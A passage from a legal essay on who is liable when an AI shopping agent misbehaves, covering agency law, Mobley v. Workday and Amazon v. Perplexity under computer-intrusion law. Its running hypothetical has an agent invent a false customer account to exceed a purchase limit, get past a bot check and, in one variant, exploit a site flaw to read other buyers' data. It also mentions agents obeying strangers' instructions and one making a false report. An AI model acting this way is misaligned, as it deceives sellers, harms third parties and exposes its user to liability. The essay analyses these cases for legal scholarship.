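The Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018) shows how much ignorance can protect a company. Click Media, a marketing company, paid another firm to find people who wanted payday loans, and the firm did so by sending text messages that broke federal law. Kristensen, who had received one, argued that Click Media had ratified the messages by taking the benefit without investigating. The court disagreed because Click Media's contract allowed text messages but required the firm to obey the law, and the use of an ordinary marketing method was not a red flag.

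Suppose the agent bought four tickets through the user's own account and two through the false one. If all six simply arrive, she knows she has six tickets but not how the agent got them. Buying through an AI agent is no more suspicious in itself than advertising by text message, so on the reasoning in *Kristensen* she has not ratified the false account by going to the concert. It would be different if two of the tickets carried a stranger's name or the agent's summary mentioned a new account, because she would then have the kind of clue that Click Media lacked.

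Once the user knows what the agent did, keeping the two extra tickets becomes risky. DeMott, the scholar responsible for drafting the *Restatement*, writes in *Ratification* that a court may infer consent when a principal receives and keeps the benefit of an unauthorized act. DeMott adds that the principal may plead ignorance of the details or claim an independent right to the benefit. The user could claim such a right to the four tickets from her own account, though the seller may reply that the whole order broke its terms. She has no obvious claim to the other two except through the false account.

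The user also cannot keep the two seats and reject the false name. Most legal systems do not let a principal ratify only the parts of a transaction that suit her when this would affect the other party. Under the *Restatement*, someone who ratifies a contract also takes on the legal consequences of any unauthorized statements that persuaded the other side to agree. The seller agreed to sell two more tickets because the agent presented a new customer, so a user who keeps them with full knowledge may become liable for the deception as well as the price. In variant B, where she resells two tickets, the resale would be strong evidence of acceptance if she already knew about the account. DeMott notes that ratification can also expose a principal to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the wrongdoer.

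Her safest course is to tell the seller promptly and offer the two tickets back. Accepting a refund should not by itself count against her. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim without permission for $25,000 and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The court would not treat the payment as a clear acceptance of the settlement, because nothing he signed for the fund showed that he meant to accept it.

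In the United States, the seller can withdraw from an unauthorized sale until the principal ratifies it. In England, the principal can ratify even after the seller tries to withdraw, and so can still hold the seller to the bargain. But English law does not let an undisclosed principal ratify. If the seller thought it was dealing with the invented customer, it could not use ratification against the user, and she could not use it to keep the seats.

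This applies only if the software counts as an agent. In *Kristensen* the court also cleared three lenders and another intermediary because the firm that sent the messages was not their agent and did not claim to be. If the software is merely a tool, it cannot commit an unauthorized act for its user to ratify, and the seller would argue instead that the user had bought all six tickets herself from the start.

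### Errands and detours

Different rules apply to harm to strangers, because they have no contract with the user and never relied on her agent's authority. An employer is vicariously liable only for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work.

The classic statement of the limit comes from *Joel v. Morison*, an English case of 1834. A horse and cart knocked down a pedestrian in the City of London and broke a bone in his leg. The driver worked for Morison, who said his cart had no reason to be in that part of town. The judge told the jury that Morison was liable if the driver had made a detour while on Morison's business, even against Morison's implied orders, but not if the driver was "on a frolic of his own". The jury awarded the pedestrian £30.

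The *Restatement* keeps the distinction. An employee leaves the scope of employment only when he acts in an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Under the *Restatement*, an agent counts as an employee if the principal directs his way of working or is entitled to do so. An unpaid helper can qualify.

A personal AI agent fits this definition awkwardly. Because the user leaves the method to the software, it looks more like an independent contractor, and people are generally not liable for the wrongs of contractors they hire. But the user can often watch the agent work, interrupt it or refuse to approve an action, and a court determined to find control could point to those powers.

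If a court did treat the agent as her employee, the limit on scope would rarely protect her. In variant A, the agent exploits a flaw in the seller's site and reads other buyers' data. As long as it does so to get the tickets, it is still acting within the scope of its work. Software has no personal errands that would count as a frolic. The nearest equivalent may be an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions, as some did in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, and so stops serving its user. A consumer would therefore be liable for almost anything her agent did in pursuit of a task, including methods she could not have imagined. Courts may hesitate to put that burden on someone who asked for concert tickets.

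Under the tool view, the user has more protection here, although she loses the contract defense that the agent exceeded its authority. A tool cannot commit a wrong for which its owner is vicariously liable. The buyers whose data the agent read would have to show that the user herself was at fault, or find a law that makes her liable without fault.

The *Restatement* has a separate rule for agents who use apparent authority to commit or conceal a wrong. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of a shop assistant who lies to a customer about what a bicycle is made of. The owner is liable because he presented the assistant as someone who could sell it. An agent that lied to a seller while using the user's own account might fall under this rule. The case of the invented customer probably would not, because the seller did not rely on any connection with the user.

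### The user's own carelessness

A user can also be liable for her own negligence, and here it matters less whether the software is an agent or a tool. The *Restatement* makes a principal liable for harm caused by her negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. H2O's example is a pizza shop that hires a driver it knows always drives blindfolded. An Arizona court adopted an older version of the rule in 1981. That version, quoted in vLex's *Negligent Hiring, Retention or Supervision* (2011), covers improper or ambiguous orders and the use of "improper persons or instrumentalities" in risky work. Its wording would include software whether the software is an agent or a tool.

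The user can hardly be called careless for choosing a well-known shopping agent and asking it for six tickets. She did not know about the limit, and the task posed no obvious danger to anyone. Nor can a court reasonably expect her to list every method the agent must avoid. Even Anthropic's list in the Philadelphia test did not rule out a false witness statement.

The seller would have a better case if the user had chosen the agent because its maker advertised that it could get past bot checks. The case would also be stronger if the user had turned off purchase approvals, or let the agent keep buying after the seller complained about it, because she would have ignored a risk she could easily have reduced.

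Even then, the type of loss may limit the claim. A related rule on choosing contractors, quoted in a decision on FindLaw, covers only physical harm to third persons. American courts also often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which is most of what a ticket seller suffers when an agent buys two seats too many. The buyers in variant A might claim a more serious injury, but they would have to show that a reasonable user could have foreseen it. The developer would find it much harder to deny that it could have foreseen the injury, because it has test results and logs from other users.

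## How agency law reaches the developer

Software cannot be a legal agent, but the developer that runs it can. A court could treat the developer as the user's agent, which would owe duties to the user and be liable for its own wrongs. It could instead treat the developer as a principal that is liable for whatever the software does. Or it could treat the developer as an independent contractor. The user would then usually not be liable for the developer's wrongs, and injured people would have to sue the developer.

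### The developer as the user's agent

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay on hiring software, divides the *Restatement*'s definition of agency into four elements: the principal's assent, the agent's action on the principal's behalf, the principal's control, and the agent's consent. The agent can consent just by starting the work.

The developer of a consumer agent seems to meet most of these requirements. The user signs up and assigns a task for her own benefit, and the developer's system starts work on it. A company can also consent.

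The user of an AI agent probably has enough control to meet agency law's requirement, since she can add instructions during a task, stop it, or cancel her subscription. Chang quotes a federal appeals court that distinguished the "minimal level of control" needed for agency from the much greater control that makes an agent an employee. A lawyer, for example, is a client's agent even though the client cannot dictate the lawyer's professional judgment.

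It is harder to tell whether the developer agreed to buy tickets for the user or only to supply a program she uses to buy them herself. *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests that a hypothetical literary agency that uses AI to pitch authors' books to publishers could be the authors' legal agent. The paper finds no agency relationship when a coding assistant updates a user's blog, because the assistant works under the user's name and not its own. Buying four tickets through the user's account looks more like the blog example, but the invented customer fits neither.

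A developer's terms of service may say that the developer is nobody's agent. Under the *Restatement*, the parties' label does not determine whether the developer is an agent if the four elements are present, although a contract can narrow the resulting duties.

If the developer is an agent, its main duty is loyalty. Riedl and Desai describe a human agent who is given $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000. He may not keep the difference. Desai and Riedl apply the same principle to a shopping agent told to buy a phonograph for less than $450. One shop sells the phonograph for $300, but the agent buys the identical model for $350 from another shop because the developer has a deal with that shop. The user stays within her budget and may never learn that she overpaid. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

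The developer would also have to stay within its authority and use the care and skill of comparable agents. The *Restatement* holds agents with special skill to a higher standard, and *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that a company claims such skill when it advertises software for complex tasks. Kolt warns that a higher standard for specialized AI agents may lead rich developers to avoid building them and leave the work to smaller companies whose products are less safe.

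An agent must also tell the principal any facts he knows she would want to know, and the four-ticket limit is clearly such a fact. Nobody at the developer knew about the limit, though the model may have read it on the seller's page. Kolt notes that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent "knows" or should know.

In the ticket example, this theory would help the user most. If opening a false account was outside the agent's authority and the seller cancelled the two extra tickets without a refund, the developer would owe her $300. The developer would also owe her the $180 overspend if the agent had ignored her $120 price cap.

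The seller, too, could sue the developer for misrepresentation, because agents are liable for their own torts even when they act for someone else. The seller would have to show that the false name was the developer's statement. If the software is a tool, a developer that runs it on its own servers is arguably using it as much as the customer is.

The seller could also try a contract rule that makes an agent a party to the contract if he hides that he is acting for somebody else. As Desai and Riedl explain, the other side could only have judged the agent's own ability to pay. On that basis, the developer might owe the price of the tickets sold to the invented customer. The argument is untested, and the seller did not think it was dealing with the developer either.

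Agency law can also work against the user. A principal must reimburse her agent for the costs, including legal costs, of acting within his authority. If the user had told the software to get six tickets "whatever it takes", the developer might try to recover its legal bill from her.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on whether a software company can be its customer's agent is about job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

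Federal employment discrimination law defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in Northern California, allowed part of the case against Workday to proceed on that basis. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

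In her view, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process", not just applying the employers' criteria by rote. She contrasted it with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the employer made the decision. She also found nothing in the statutes that treats delegation to an automated system differently from delegation to a person.

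Chang argues that the right to control satisfies agency law's control requirement, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers that use Workday cannot inspect its decision rules, but they can cancel the contract, switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections.

The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 or over nationwide to join the age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the age statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. The court disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal before a final judgment.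 In September 2026, Chang expected the case to reach summary judgment, a decision without a trial, within the next few years. So far the court has decided only that Workday could be an agent if Mobley's allegations are true.

Some of the reasoning also applies to consumer agents. Chang argues that the discrimination statutes use the ordinary common-law meaning of "agent". If he is right, a company that makes decisions for a shopper could be her agent too.

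Under the discrimination statutes, an agent counts as an employer, so a job applicant can sue it directly. Ordinary contract law has no such rule, and an agent who openly buys for a named customer usually isn't a party to the sale. In tort, the developer is liable for its own wrongs whether or not it is anybody's agent. The ticket seller therefore gains little from a ruling that the developer is an agent, but the user gains a lot, because the developer's duties of loyalty, obedience and care to the user depend on that status.

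The case was also about discrimination, and Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the court read the discrimination laws broadly, partly to avoid loopholes in liability. The federal agency that enforces those laws had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory. A judge deciding who pays for two concert tickets would have less reason to define an agent so broadly. California adopted a similar theory in October 2025, but also in discrimination law, when new regulations defined an employer's agent to include anyone who exercises a function "traditionally exercised by the employer", even through an automated system.

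Chang's own test is who held the power to decide. He applies it to *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and recognized within about 90 minutes that the answer was false. The journalist chose the prompt and judged the result, so on Chang's view he remained the decision-maker. But Chang thinks a formal right to overrule the software is not enough if people almost never use it.

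In the ticket example, the user decided to buy six tickets at $150, and confirmed that decision if she approved the order. The software invented a customer without any such decision from her. Under Chang's reasoning, the developer therefore looks like a toolmaker for the purchase and an agent for the false account, though no court has divided a consumer's errand this way.

### The developer as the principal

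A developer writes the product's standing instructions, updates the software and can shut it down, and may also train the model. It has far more control than the user, who can do little more than set the task and stop it. Desai and Riedl discuss OpenAI's model specification of February 2025, under which models should follow the deploying company's instructions first, then those of whoever built the product, and then the user's. They conclude that an AI agent that followed a company's instructions over its user's would legally be the company's agent.

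Software cannot be an agent under the *Restatement* because it cannot consent. Agency also requires acting on the principal's behalf, and it is debatable whether the software acts for the developer or the user, because the developer earns money from the errand but the user gets the tickets.

A court could still apply the employment rules by analogy. The developer would then be liable for the stolen data in variant A even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. That liability is easier to justify for a developer than for a consumer, because the developer shaped the software's behavior and can spread the cost over all its customers.

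Kolt cites a warning by Matthew Oliver, another scholar of agency law and AI, that basing liability on control could backfire, because a company could reduce its liability by controlling its software less. Kolt would instead consider who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He also suggests adapting the rule on negligent selection, training and supervision to the companies that design and run AI agents. Under his approach, a developer that stopped reading its agents' logs would weaken its legal position.

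*Agents Aren't Agents* considers and rejects an arrangement in which the developer is the user's agent and the software is a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. A subagent must be personally liable to the principal, here the user, and must put the principal's interests above those of the agent who made the appointment. Software meets neither requirement, because it has no assets to pay damages from and the developer's instructions override the user's. The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the developer, with full responsibility for what its software does.

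The subagent rule may be more useful when two companies are involved, because the model's maker is a legal person. If a firm sells a shopping agent that runs on another company's model, a court could regard the model's maker as the firm's subagent, and the firm would answer to the user for the maker's conduct. Chang would exclude from the rule a company that only publishes a model for others to download and run, since nobody has delegated a task to it.

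### The developer as an independent contractor

An independent contractor decides how to produce the result he has promised, and a developer fits that description well. The developer often runs the agent on its own computers for many customers at once. The user cannot retrain the model or see most of its instructions, so she has too little control to count as the developer's employer.

A contractor can also be an agent. Lawyers, for example, run their own practices but can bind their clients to settlements. If the developer is both the user's contractor and her agent, it can commit her to purchases she authorized and owes her loyalty, but she is usually not liable for its torts.

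In the ticket example, the user would owe the price of the seats she authorized, but in variant A she would not be liable for the stolen data merely because the agent was working for her. She would be liable if she had told the agent to break in or later ratified what it did. Otherwise, the other buyers would have to sue the developer and prove that the developer itself had done something wrong.

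This is probably the best fit for an ordinary consumer. It spares her liability for methods she could not see or choose, but it does not automatically make the developer liable. The seller and the other buyers still have to identify a rule that the developer broke.

### Can agency law discipline an AI agent?

One problem Kolt draws from agency law is unequal information. A user can't easily tell beforehand what an agent can do, or afterwards whether it did the job properly. Another is discretion, and Kolt suggests building agents that are uncertain about what their users want, because such agents would be more likely to ask. A third is loyalty, because the user may not know that the developer's interests conflict with hers.

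Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, would work well on AI agents. Bonuses and fines influence people because people want money, but programming an AI agent to seek money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which bonuses can't fix. Monitoring is difficult because agents work quickly and in large numbers, and checking every step can take a person about as much work as doing the task. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways.

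These are good reasons not to rely on penalties aimed at the software. They are much weaker objections to holding the developer liable, because a company does respond to the prospect of paying damages. Kolt accepts this and argues that developers, the companies that deploy agents, and users should share liability.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about control because engineers can make a program report its actions and leave it little room to depart from its instructions, whereas a human agent can hide what he did. They criticize Kolt for describing technical ways to monitor agents and then doubting that monitoring will work. They also stress that an agent cannot buy anything without the seller's cooperation. Sellers already check identities and payments, and many deal with other software only through an API, an interface built for that purpose, on conditions they set.

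Anthropic was slow to find the false homicide tip in its own logs, which supports Kolt's doubts about monitoring. The seller's cooperation is also a weak safeguard when an agent uses an ordinary browser. In the ticket example, the seller cooperates only because it mistakes the software for a new customer.

Developers commonly train their models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Desai and Riedl also propose training them for loyalty to the user and disclosure to the people the agent deals with. Disclosure would let a shop know it was dealing with software and refuse the order. Desai and Riedl describe their proposal as "soft law", which creates expectations that the government does not directly enforce, so it would not by itself give the user with the overpriced phonograph a claim.

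Loyalty would not help the seller either, because an agent loyal only to its user has reason to buy all six tickets. Kolt therefore argues that AI agents should consider other people's interests too. *Agents Aren't Agents* borrows the term "AI henchmen" for software that obeys one person even when the command is illegal or harmful. Human agents have to obey only lawful instructions, but an instruction to exceed a shop's purchase limit is not always unlawful.

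### What the word "agent" leads users to expect

*Agents Aren't Agents* objects that comparing AI agents to legal agents can mislead consumers. An assistant that chats, remembers preferences and runs errands resembles a personal representative, and companies advertise it as one. Users may conclude that it is their legal agent, that it is more loyal than a person because it has no interests of its own, and that it owes them the duties a human agent would. The software has no such duties, and although the company may owe users some, its terms of service can require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap damages. Most AI services also have no licensing body like those that can discipline lawyers.

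Such a mistake can cost a user money. If she believes that her shopping agent must get her the best deal, she has no reason to compare prices, so she will not find the phonograph for $300.

Desai and Riedl worry that the more people speak of software as an independent actor, the easier it becomes for a company to disown what its software does, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. A consumer could then expect loyalty from an agent whose developer denies responsibility for it.

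The objection is stronger against using the word "agent" than against applying agency law. *Agents Aren't Agents* itself accepts that the company could be the user's legal agent, and under the *Restatement*, agency depends on the facts of a relationship, not its name. Calling a product "your personal agent" does not create a duty of loyalty, but it could help a user prove that the developer had agreed to act for her, even if the terms of service say otherwise.

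## Who accesses a website: Amazon v. Perplexity

Where agency law does not make a developer liable for its agent's actions, a platform has to find a rule that the developer itself broke. Amazon relied on computer intrusion laws in its lawsuit against Perplexity. The case depended on who accesses a website when an AI agent visits it for a customer, a question courts had rarely had to decide.

### What Amazon had to prove

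The first version of the CFAA, which Congress passed in 1984, covered only computers that held national security or financial data and those that the government used. Since 1996 the Act has covered any "protected computer", including one used in interstate commerce or communication, so practically every online shop's servers qualify.

Amazon sued under section 1030(a)(2), which concerns obtaining information through unauthorized access. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) lists the five elements of such a claim. The company that sues must show that the defendant:

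1. intentionally accessed a computer;
2. had no authorization to do so, or exceeded the access it was authorized to have;
3. obtained information that way;
4. obtained it from a protected computer; and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 in total, to one or more persons, within a year.

California's parallel statute is the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) of 1987. It forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or knowingly causing such access. Its definition of access includes "causing input" to a computer's logical or memory functions, which could cover a single click on a web page. Amazon argued that the law has simpler rules on permission and that it doesn't require proof that the defendant obtained any information.

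### An agent that did not identify itself

A browser sends websites a label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software making the request. Developers can use this label to identify an AI agent, which lets a website block it. Perplexity decided not to identify the assistant in its Comet browser this way. After the launch, Amazon repeated its earlier warning that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. At first Amazon recognized and blocked the assistant. The companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the label to get around the block.

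In a letter to Perplexity on October 31, Amazon (2025) complained that hiding the agent interfered with its management of security risks. It also objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for the data's security. Amazon sued in November. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint cited press reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data.

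Perplexity argued that Amazon was protecting its advertising, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for ads. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (McCarthy, 2026) calls that line a bit cute but basically right. Amazon earns money from product placement and from nudging shoppers to buy more, and an agent told to find a toaster for under $100 ignores both.

### The injunction and the appeal

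On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during the lawsuit. She had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. Her short written order followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision under which users' consent is not enough to authorize access once a platform has withdrawn its own consent. She cited the hours Amazon's employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet as evidence of loss.

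McCarthy criticizes the order because it doesn't address whether an AI agent is more like a browser or a human assistant with a borrowed password. He adds that the outcome was predictable, because courts have almost always found a CFAA violation when software enters a password-protected account after the platform has sent a cease-and-desist letter.

Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that the company based the figure on its market valuation and that the judge refused for lack of information. The Ninth Circuit then paused the injunction just before it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

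Both sides argued the appeal largely through analogies. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's browser, Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct the agent in the store. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Amazon wrote that Perplexity could no more disclaim access than an arsonist could blame the postman for a mail bomb. Perplexity objected that this analogy treated its users as deliverymen carrying out its instructions. Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison at the June hearing, according to a news story on Stockopedia, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

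### Why the court held that the user had entered

On August 4, 2026, the three judges set the injunction aside because they thought Amazon was unlikely to prove the first element, access.

Section 1030(a)(2) punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, and the word covers both individuals and companies. The assistant is a tool, so only Perplexity or the user could be the intruder.

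The judges took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that defines it as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or database. Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The judges held that the user had entered Amazon's servers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

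The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, supported the same answer. It applies even in civil lawsuits because the statute's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. Judge Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for conspiring with Perplexity or helping it, which he thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted.

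The opinion seems to depend on both the customer's request and the location of her browser, but it doesn't explain what should happen when only one of these facts is present. The browser's location can't be the whole explanation, because a criminal who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to break into a bank has surely accessed the bank's computers, although only the laptop contacts them. Amazon's customers, unlike the laptop's owner, asked for the visit.

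The California claim failed for the same reason. The court accepted that CDAFA's definition of access might be broader, but again found that it was the user who accessed the computer or caused the access. This part of the ruling is less convincing. Perplexity's servers worked out the steps to take on Amazon's pages, and those steps sent input to Amazon's computers, so the company seems to have at least shared in causing the access.

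The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. They considered a worse shopping experience too abstract an injury. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. The judges concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a young technology.

### What the ruling left open

Because the claim failed on access, the judges did not reach authorization or loss, and they did not decide that Amazon must admit AI agents. They considered Perplexity's failure to identify its agent central to the dispute, but it did not affect the outcome because they resolved the claim on access alone. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the judges concluded that Amazon will probably lose on these claims but did not end the case.

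Judge Smith listed other limits to the ruling. On different facts, a developer might control its agent in a way that makes the developer itself the one accessing the platform's servers. The court did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. It also noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its customers.

Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

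Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The court had said its answer might change on a different record, and Amazon will have one if it can prove that those servers did more than the judges believed.

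In the same week, Amazon blocked Muse, a new AI agent from Meta. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin notes that both the notice and the new complaint rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

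### The earlier cases on access and authorization

*Power Ventures* still matters if a court finds that the developer accessed the website. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotional campaign, it caused Facebook messages to be sent to its users' friends, and continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable because it needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. The judges in Amazon's case did not overrule this decision, and said only that the earlier court had assumed, without discussion, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers.

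Perplexity's best precedent on access was *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial court decision. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to users as they browsed normally, and the court declined to treat this as access to Facebook's computers. The Ninth Circuit found the comparison imperfect because Comet's assistant moves through Amazon's store and doesn't just record what appears on the screen.

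*Van Buren* favors users and their agents on the question of authorization. A police sergeant looked up a license plate in return for money, which his department's policy forbade. The Supreme Court held that since he was entitled to use the database, his improper purpose did not make the search a federal crime. The Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too.

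*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) applied the idea to web pages. hiQ collected data from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without a password, and the Ninth Circuit thought the CFAA probably did not forbid this. The decision offers little direct protection to an agent working inside a customer's password-protected account. It matters more to the Amazon case because it stated that Congress aimed the CFAA at hacking. The court also noted that website owners have other claims, including breach of contract and trespass to chattels (interference with their equipment).

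The facts of *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018) are closer to those of an agent running errands. Rimini provided technical support to Oracle's customers and used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for them, although Oracle's terms prohibited the method. The Ninth Circuit held that using a forbidden method to take data does not violate the California statute if the taking itself is generally permitted. A shopping agent that reads prices for a signed-in customer fits this holding well. But Rimini's customers were entitled to the materials, so the holding doesn't protect an agent that takes something its user could not have obtained herself.

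### When the agent runs on the developer's servers

Comet runs on the customer's computer, but cloud browsers such as OpenAI's run on their developers' machines. The developer of a cloud agent therefore looks like the visitor under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about which computer contacts the website. *Power Ventures* would then apply, and a letter from the platform might be enough to end the developer's authorization.

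That would be a strange place to draw the line, because two customers could give the same instruction about the same shop and only one of their agents' developers would risk liability for hacking. Copyright law offers a different model. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's account of the appeal, compares the case to *Cablevision*, which was about a video recording service. The court held that the customers made the copies because they had pressed the button. A cloud agent's user also starts the process, but the agent chooses most of the steps itself, whereas a recorder copies the program its user chose.

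Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes asking whose task the agent was performing, regardless of where the computer is located. Courts would presume that the developer inherits the user's authorization while its agent carries out the user's task. The platform could rebut this presumption by showing that a particular visit served the developer's own purposes, such as using a customer's account to collect product data for a separate business. The developer would then have abandoned the user's task, much as the cart driver in *Joel v. Morison* might have abandoned his employer's, and could be liable under the CFAA as an intruder.

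Wu takes the idea partly from a 2016 article by Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law. Kerr argued that giving someone an account confers rights on the account holder "and her agents", but that a third party with her password is authorized only while acting for her and has narrower rights than she does. Kerr was writing about authorization, so on this view a developer could enter the website itself and still have permission to be there, without anyone treating the company's server as if it were the customer. This view is hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures*, though, since Facebook's users had also consented.

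One argument for the presumption is that people should know beforehand what a criminal statute forbids, and neither the user nor the developer can easily tell how a court will classify a particular arrangement of servers. The presumption also depends on the purpose of the visit, which seems closer to what people mean by intrusion. But the platform never sees the user's instructions, so it would often have to sue before it could find out whom the agent was acting for. Wu replies that platforms can examine the requests that reach their servers and obtain the remaining information during the lawsuit.

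Wu's rule would be harder to apply when motives are mixed. If an agent buys a phonograph from a more expensive shop because its developer has a deal there, it is serving both the user and the developer. A court would have to decide whether the developer's interest was strong enough to make the visit the developer's own.

Wu also argues that hiding the agent from Amazon should make no difference. The customers' passwords remained valid, so in his view Amazon's block was just a rule about which software they could use, "dressed in code". This is debatable, because Amazon's block was a technical barrier. *Van Buren* left open whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether contracts and policies can too, and technical barriers count under either reading. Someone who gets round a working block after a written warning is also in a weaker position than someone who only breaks a term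 in the small print.

### If the user is the one who entered

The ruling protects Perplexity by treating its customer as the person who accessed Amazon. Goldman, commenting on the decision, asks what this means for the customer's own liability. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make customers accomplices to hacking. But under the judges' theory, the customer is the principal offender if a visit turns out to be unauthorized, depending on whether she intended it.

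A user whose agent makes an ordinary purchase through her valid account faces little risk of liability for hacking. Amazon has allowed her to use the account, and *Van Buren* suggests that breaking a rule about how to use it is not hacking. Her risk would rise if Amazon closed the account and her agent opened another. Wu notes that the record contains no evidence that Amazon has closed any customer's account for using Comet. This is understandable, since a retailer would rather have a dispute with an AI company than with its own customers.

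Goldman also worries that if every website can create legal barriers through its terms, ordinary users could incur serious liability just by failing to check its terms before each visit. He accepts that site owners need legal power against hostile attacks, but he expects them to claim more than they need.

### The platforms' case for refusing agents

Amazon says that companies offering to buy things for customers from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. It gives food delivery apps as an example. Constantin reports that Amazon complained specifically that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

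Shops have reasons to know when software is using an account. Even McCarthy, who thinks the CFAA is the wrong tool, accepts that platforms have real interests in account security and fraud prevention. A shop that cannot distinguish an agent from its customer may also miss a thief using similar software. A shop can block an agent without the developer's cooperation, as Amazon's engineers showed by building a digital fingerprint of Comet from network traffic. But blocking costs money, and the developer can respond by disguising its agent better.

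These are good arguments for requiring agents to identify themselves, but less persuasive ones for letting platforms refuse every agent, because a platform may want to exclude a rival or protect its advertising. Amazon's position is also weakened by its own "Buy for Me" feature, which completes purchases on other retailers' websites. Some brands have objected that the feature included their products without permission.

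Negotiated access would resolve many of the security complaints. Wu points to Shopify, which lets AI agents buy through its own checkout, and to a standard from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe that lets shops sell through AI agents. An agent that uses such a channel has the platform's authorization, so it hardly matters who accessed the site. Wu would still let platforms that refuse to negotiate block agents technically, close accounts and bring contract claims.

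### Six tickets, bought from two places

Suppose first that the ticket agent runs in the user's own browser, as Comet does. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user, not the developer, accessed the seller's website. Buying the four tickets through her own account did not involve unauthorized access, because the seller had given her access. The four-ticket limit restricts what customers may buy, so after *Van Buren*, breaking it is probably not unauthorized access either.

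The second account is more doubtful because the agent got past a technical barrier, a test meant to keep out automated buyers. It helps the user that she could have passed the test in person, so it excluded her software and not her. The seller would answer that it had never given her a second account.

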